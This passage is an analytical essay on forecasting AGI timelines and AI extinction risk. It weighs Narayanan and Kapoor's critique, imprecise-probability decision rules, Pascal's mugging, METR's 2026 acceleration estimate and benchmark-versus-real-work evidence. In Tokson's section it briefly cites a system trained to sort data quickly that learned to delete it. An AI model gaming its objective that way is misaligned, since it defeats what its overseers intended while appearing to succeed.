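Alexander also claims that anyone with "total uncertainty" about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question whose words mean nothing. 50% seems right here, because we have no more reason to believe that bloxors are greeblic than that they aren't.

同Answering 50% whenever one knows nothing fails as a general rule. Suppose someone with no idea when AGI will arrive gives a 50% chance that it will first arrive in the 2030s, and the same for the 2040s and the 2050s. These chances add up to 150%, although AGI can first arrive in only one of those decades. They could instead list the possibilities and give each an equal share, but the answer would depend on how they divided them up. If the list is "in the 2030s", "at some other time" and "never", the 2030s get a third. If they split "at some other time"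 into "before 2030" and "after 2039", the 2030s get only a quarter. *On Having No Clue* explains why picking the most reasonable division doesn't solve the problem. A division is reasonable only if its parts are equally likely, which is what it was supposed to establish. Alexander's own objection to the list of alien stories also applies to the 50% rule, since "yes" and "no" are just a list of two.

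He doesn't rely on the 50% rule himself. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% after a lot of thought, and he asked Cowen to say whether "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5% or 1%. That challenge still holds even though the rule fails, because ignorance doesn't justify a low number any more than it justifies 50%, and it might not justify any single number.

### Three ways to justify a number

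Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case against the numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They do not object to forecasts as research or as a guide to private decisions. But they think a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons, and that a forecaster has only three ways to supply those reasons.

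The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. This is harder in politics, but even though no country had left the euro before 2015, a forecaster could still look at how often countries had withdrawn from other agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

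The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted model, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

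That leaves subjective judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

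A good forecasting record doesn't make these estimates reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse by one standard scoring method, and around a trillion by another. So someone could overestimate every tiny risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters do overestimate the risk from AI, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

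Most of this is convincing for extinction, but it applies much less to timelines. The scoring problem is about telling 1% from one in a million, while people who disagree about AGI within 20 years are often as far apart as 5% and 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones and build a track record doing so. They discuss a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and write that if they believed it, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. They didn't believe it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. So their low concern in 2024 rested partly on a view about when AGI would arrive.

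A reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a prediction about something without precedent. Their best defence is that those who want to limit freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

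Deciding to do nothing also depends on a probability. A $10 billion precaution that would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion is worth buying if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that declines is acting as though the chance is lower. The government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 12%, because the precaution is worth buying in both cases.

### From distrust of numbers to resilience

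In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that instead of relying on such numbers, governments should prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and research on how criminals actually use AI.

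Not every policy passes this test. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is more like earlier technologies, the restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Releasing models openly has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that compromise won't remove this conflict. They cautiously favour openness for now but are ready to change course, and that preference must depend on some view of which future is more likely.

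*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts some precaution but says it needs a stronger justification when the harm hasn't yet happened, when the burden falls on people who wouldn't cause it, or when officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. The paper also argues that restricting leading models gains only a few months before similar ones become widely available. It recommends working instead on "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay for tests of hospitals' computer systems and require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

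In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November essay announcing a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects. They think too few others do both. In their view, many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. The essay contradicts the reading that Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is overhyped.

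Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are running tests to get early warning of it. In the first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want resilience to become central to managing the risks, with alignment as only one part of the defence.

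This view is compatible with AGI in 5 years or in 30, so it doesn't support a near-zero estimate. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about catastrophic risk than about jobs because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves said in May, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt before using AI to do harm.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

Someone who distrusts single numbers can still use probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each give a precise probability. If the members' figures for some event run from 1% to 20%, the person's belief is that whole range, and no single figure in it is the right one.

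A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why this might be sensible. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. But both choices make sense for someone who puts the chance of red at exactly one third and the chance of blue anywhere from zero to two thirds, and who prefers to bet on known odds.

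When a probability is given as a range, an option no longer has a single expected value, so people need a new rule for choosing. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several. An invented example shows how three of them differ. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and its probability if nobody acts is between 1% and 20%. Each figure in the last three columns is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

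| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | If the chance is 1% | If it is 7% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | none | 10 | 70 | 200 |
| Prepare | 2 | 30% | 9 | 51 | 142 |
| Moderate restrictions | 17 | 49% | 22 | 53 | 119 |
| Severe restrictions | 30 | 70% | 33 | 51 | 90 |

- **Maximality** rejects a policy only if some other policy is better at every probability in the range. It rules out doing nothing, because preparing is always better, and permits the other three.
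- **E-admissibility** permits only policies that are best at some probability in the range. It also rules out moderate restrictions, which are never the best choice.
- **Gamma-maximin** looks at each policy's worst expected result and picks the least bad. It chooses severe restrictions, because 90 is the lowest figure in the last column.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three of these rules reject a policy if another is better under every probability in the range, and give the usual answer if the range shrinks to a single number.

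The choice between policies depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the bottom were 0.1%, maximality would permit doing nothing, because at that level preparation has a lower expected value than doing nothing. If the top were 5%, gamma-maximin would choose preparation over restrictions. So people can still argue just as fiercely about which numbers to include in the range. The robust policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour avoid most of this argument. If preparing also brought 3 units of unrelated benefit, such as hospitals that are harder to hack, it would be better than doing nothing even if the chance of catastrophe were zero.

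The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out an awkward consequence of using ranges of probabilities. Suppose one bet wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2046 and loses $10 if it doesn't, while a second bet loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose range for arrival runs from 10% to 90% may turn down the first because it looks bad at 10%, and the second because it looks bad at 90%. A government could make the same mistake with two policies, one that helps if AGI comes early and one that helps if it comes late, so it should consider them together.

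### Tokson's case for regulating anyway

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He also thinks a huge number of existing laws would be invalid under the principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

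For a new technology with a serious chance of catastrophe, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, this rule favors doing nothing. None of the policies in the table removes the danger completely, so the worst outcome for each is the full catastrophe plus the cost of the policy, and doing nothing costs the least. Tokson needs something like gamma-maximin, which gives a policy credit for making the catastrophe less likely. He also limits his rule to risks that are more than trivial, so a regulator has to judge at least roughly how likely the catastrophe is.

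Tokson thinks people can make that judgement by breaking the risk into parts, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the results. For whether AI will surpass people in general, they can look at the areas where it already has. For misalignment, they can look at existing failures, such as a system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it. For what happens to a less capable species, they can look at extinctions, which have become 100 to 1,000 times as frequent since humans came to dominate the planet.

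This method partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because each precedent has to resemble only one part of the problem. However, the precedents show only that such things happen, not how often they would happen with AI. Small changes to each estimate can also greatly change their product, as with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions, so the method supports a wide range better than it supports a single number.

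Tokson also relies on the claim that most AI experts give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording of the question. That is still a lot of experts, and his main argument doesn't need a majority. He wanted modest rules, such as the safety requirements in a California bill that the state's governor vetoed two weeks later. Such rules are much easier to justify with a vague estimate than a halt to AI development.

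### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky called a related problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if you refuse. However unlikely you think this is, he can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Almost everyone agrees you should keep your money, although philosophers disagree about why.

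Narayanan and Kapoor think concern about AI can work the same way. If extinction is almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem. They are right to distrust an argument that would reach the same conclusion at any probability.

One way to test whether a case for action depends on this trick is to leave out future generations and count only the about 8 billion people alive now. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

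| Chance of extinction without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $125 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08 | $125 billion |

American regulators often approve safety rules that cost up to about $10 million for each life they save. By that standard the programme is a bargain at a 1% chance, and it is still worthwhile at 1 in 10,000, but not below about 1 in 80,000. Below that, its supporters would have to appeal to future generations or some other enormous stake, and the charge of mugging starts to apply. The threshold depends on how much of the risk the programme removes. If it removed only a ten-thousandth for the same money, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 800.

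These are probabilities of extinction, which are lower than probabilities of arrival. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, and extinction a 5% chance if it does, puts the overall chance of extinction at 1 in 2,000. That is far below both medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, but still too high for the charge to apply to this programme.

A small probability isn't enough to make something a mugging, either. A ten-mile drive in the United States carries roughly a one in ten million chance of death, but wearing a seat belt is still reasonable. It takes almost no effort, and crash statistics show how large the danger is and how much a belt reduces it. No such evidence supports the mugger's threat.

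Narayanan and Kapoor separately object that nobody has good enough evidence for figures like 1%, which would justify drastic measures even if one counts only people alive today. But this is a dispute about whether the 1% is right, and calling the argument Pascal's wager doesn't help to settle it. Someone with good grounds for putting the chance of extinction at one in a million can reasonably decline to pay for the programme.

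## The case for arrival within a few years, and the evidence for and against it

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI within a few years, so its argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. It bases its forecast on measurements of recent progress, which other people can compare with their own.

### The milestones and the forecast

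The group's easiest milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would keep using to write software even if that meant laying off all its human programmers. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The hardest is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. This is a stricter standard than AGI, so the group's figure for it implies at least as high a chance of AGI.

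In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of reaching the hardest milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown in progress. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

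### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

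METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

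Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published figures also depend on choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this fit the data quite well. If this is right, part of the apparent acceleration won't continue. On the other hand, the result doesn't seem to reflect what METR hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

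### From acceleration to a date

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same figure.) They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| What they extrapolate | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
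| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much extra speed-up each point on the index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered by METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method estimates how good AI already is, compared with people, at what researchers call taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results imply. It then extends the recent trend in a straight line until AI is good enough to replace the best researchers. The method is cautious in that it doesn't include any further speedup of the trend from automation. The third method does the same with a graph published by Anthropic, which places each task at some level between fully human and fully automated. The tasks have been moving toward full automation.

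The group had set out a version of the staff speed-up method in August, as a way to forecast the automated coder. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, the gain is *u* − 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this gain keeps doubling every *D* months until the speed-up reaches *U*, the level at which human programmers become dispensable:

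months to wait = *D* × log₂( (*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1) )

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a target speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the speed-up minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table keeps his target and varies the other two inputs.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
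|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 times | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

The evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. METR's own study of software developers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even the slowest combination in the table gives 2032, and this method gives a date after 2046 only if the gain nearly stops growing.

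The last method uses the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Nobody knows the right settings, so each run draws them at random from ranges the forecasters find plausible. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in most of the runs that met the first.

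### A model that was surprised

In August, even the most aggressive version of that model, Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Those are odds below 1 to 24, so someone who believed the forecast would need evidence more than 24 times as likely to appear if the speed-up was that large as if it wasn't to reach even odds. METR's report is hardly that strong, given that METR itself wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3.

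If the forecasters dismiss the 4% as the product of a faulty model, they should also put little trust in the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model run with settings they had considered unlikely. They looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they depend heavily on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

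None of this makes 2027 an unreasonable guess. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and warns against plans that fail if it takes longer. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision is March 2028.

### Kokotajlo's changes of mind

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025), his median for an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing the *AI 2027* scenario. That November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians had been later. In December, AI Futures Project's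 *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

Forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He and his coauthors had concluded that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his bar for an automated coder to an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, down from three years. By August his median was November 2027.

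In December, the forecasters lowered their estimates of AI's early contribution to research, and eleven months later a surprisingly large contribution changed their minds. It is good to revise a forecast as evidence comes in, but medians that move by a year or two in a few months can't be accurate to within a year or two. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts reflected this uncertainty, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. His August interval for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

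### How long a task AI can finish

For its best-known measure, METR times skilled workers on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's task length, which METR calls its "time horizon", is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, task length would reach a month of work (about 170 hours) by September 2027 and a year of work a year after that.

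The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems sound. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a person as exact, even where few people tried the task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizon lengths were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The estimates are also noisy where long tasks are scarce. When METR first measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

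Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but models had passed this easier range by early 2025, so it doesn't account for the growth since then.

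A bigger question is how well the measure represents ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished, without help, the research tasks that its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the result either way. They may avoid tasks they expect AI to fail, or hand over harder ones as the models improve.

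A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that AI can complete tasks of roughly three hours about half the time. That length is about a ninth of METR's top figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found an even larger gap using a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Benchmark-based estimates of that length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

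A constant gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI between June and October. If that continues, performance on real work will fall further behind performance on benchmarks, and no fixed delay will correct for it. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long trend, but a few more such reports could.

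### Choosing experiments and proving theorems

Research involves more than finishing tasks that someone else has set. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgment separately from programming. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. They also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

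This is the most direct support for the AI Futures Project's first method, which depends on research judgment continuing to improve. But the evidence comes from only eight tasks, and someone had already chosen the problems and decided how to measure success, whereas a research leader also has to decide which problems matter.

AI proofs of open problems in mathematics are a different kind of evidence, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes a specialist who had spent years on the conjecture as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.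 In November a proof produced with AI also resolved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

These successes were part of a broader pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, while the most in any earlier year was four. Counterexamples, which a fast search might find by chance, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade.

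But these results are weak evidence of how well AI would do jobs where nobody can check the answer. A proof is either valid or not, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, the source of much of the recent progress.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

AI does worse at work without a clear right answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However,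 two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's employees are specialists, so a model could do worse than them and still outperform most office workers. But the 2027 forecast is about replacing the best researchers in the world, and Epoch's standard is, if anything, too low for that.

METR found similar weaknesses. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

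The acceleration may be confined to tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. It found no such change on a test of unusual machine learning problems, though there was too little early data to be sure. This pattern fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that the gap between checkable tasks and other tasks is widening.

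AI research could be an exception because so much of it can be checked. Researchers can test, for example, whether a new training method produces a better model for the same cost. If such checks are enough to keep progress going, a company could automate most of its research with AI that still writes mediocre reports, and that AI might then find better ways to train judgment. The forecasters' critics have to explain why this wouldn't work. But METR's staff couldn't use any of the tests that AI designed, and the forecasters have to explain that result.

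### Chips, money and productivity

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second claim requires a strong feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces more research even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and the research produces better AI. The supply of chips matters because AI that does the work of thousands of researchers still needs chips to run experiments.

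Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his mind only slightly about the second. Since AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, he rejects the view that a shortage of chips would prevent any large gain. A shortage could still prevent large gains later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, and researchers couldn't find those without larger training runs. METR saw no approaching bottleneck at Anthropic, but its analysis of this is redacted.

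More chips require more money. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth has since become less certain. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. A spending slowdown would probably come too late to prevent an arrival in 2027, because companies already have the chips they would use. It would matter more for forecasts of arrival in the early 2030s, many of which assume that investment will keep growing.

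So far AI has had only small measured effects on economy-wide productivity. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". This is evidence against the idea that AI can already do most jobs, but only weak evidence about the next few years. Electrification took decades to show up in factory output, and a single company could automate its research without affecting national statistics.

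Experiments on AI research itself are more informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it should be larger. But this was one task with a measurable result, and people spend much of their time on other things. If programming takes half of someone's day and the other half can't go any faster, even instant programming would only double their output.

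### Whether an essential idea is missing

Many sceptics think AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. AI's progress on longer tasks is weak evidence against this view, because it could continue on work whose results can be checked even without the new idea. The mathematical proofs are better evidence. They refute the strong version of the claim, that language models can only recombine what people have already thought of, but they leave open whether AI can learn on the job or judge what is worth doing.

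Bouchard considers the ability to learn from little experience central. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to it by putting AI in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. According to MindStudio, OpenAI ran the test with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, which the older models in its comparison didn't have. MindStudio also reports that the organisers warned that such a score doesn't prove general intelligence. The score does make it harder to argue that current methods can't produce fast learning at all, but none of these tests measures whether AI can remember what it has learned over months of work.

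Hong's results fit the sceptics' view best. Settling for a first attempt and missing the main point of one's own findings look like failures of judgment, which more practice on checkable problems might not fix. But TasteVal found rapid improvement in one kind of judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The evidence has weakened the case that the missing idea is decades away, but it has done much less to show that nothing is missing.

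### What would change each side's mind

The two sides disagree about how AI will progress on open-ended work. If current AI lacks nothing essential, it should improve at this work as it did at checkable tasks, some months or years later. If it does lack something, scores on checkable tasks should keep rising while open-ended work improves slowly or stops improving. Repeating Epoch's test with each new model would help show which is happening. If a model met the employee standard on most tasks in 2027, sceptics should expect advanced AI much sooner than they do now. The AI Futures Project should expect it later if several generations of models did brilliantly on benchmarks but no better on Epoch's work.

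The group's forecast can also be tested soon. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the forecasters will have been wrong about something they considered likely. That wouldn't refute a median of 2030, let alone show that AGI is more than 20 years away. Evidence against the forecast could come earlier, if Anthropic's rate of progress fell back towards its old level once the effect of the Mythos models had passed.

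In a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked people which results would change their minds. Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. If AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would hardly move, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Many respondents already expected AI to beat people at day-long tasks, so they would have learned little from that result.

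The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they imagined that progress had become ten times as fast, but a gap remained.

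## Whose forecasts have been closest so far

Most of the dates people have given for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But many of the same people have forecast test scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and some of those results are now known. Their accuracy on these forecasts is a partial guide to how much to trust their AGI dates, as long as we know exactly what question each person was answering.

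### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The most quoted dates come from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 each. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

The response rate was low. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have given different answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. She knows of one underrepresented group, people who took their first degree in Asia. They expected HLMI sooner than others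 did, so including more of them would have moved the forecast earlier. She still calls the forecasts rough estimates.

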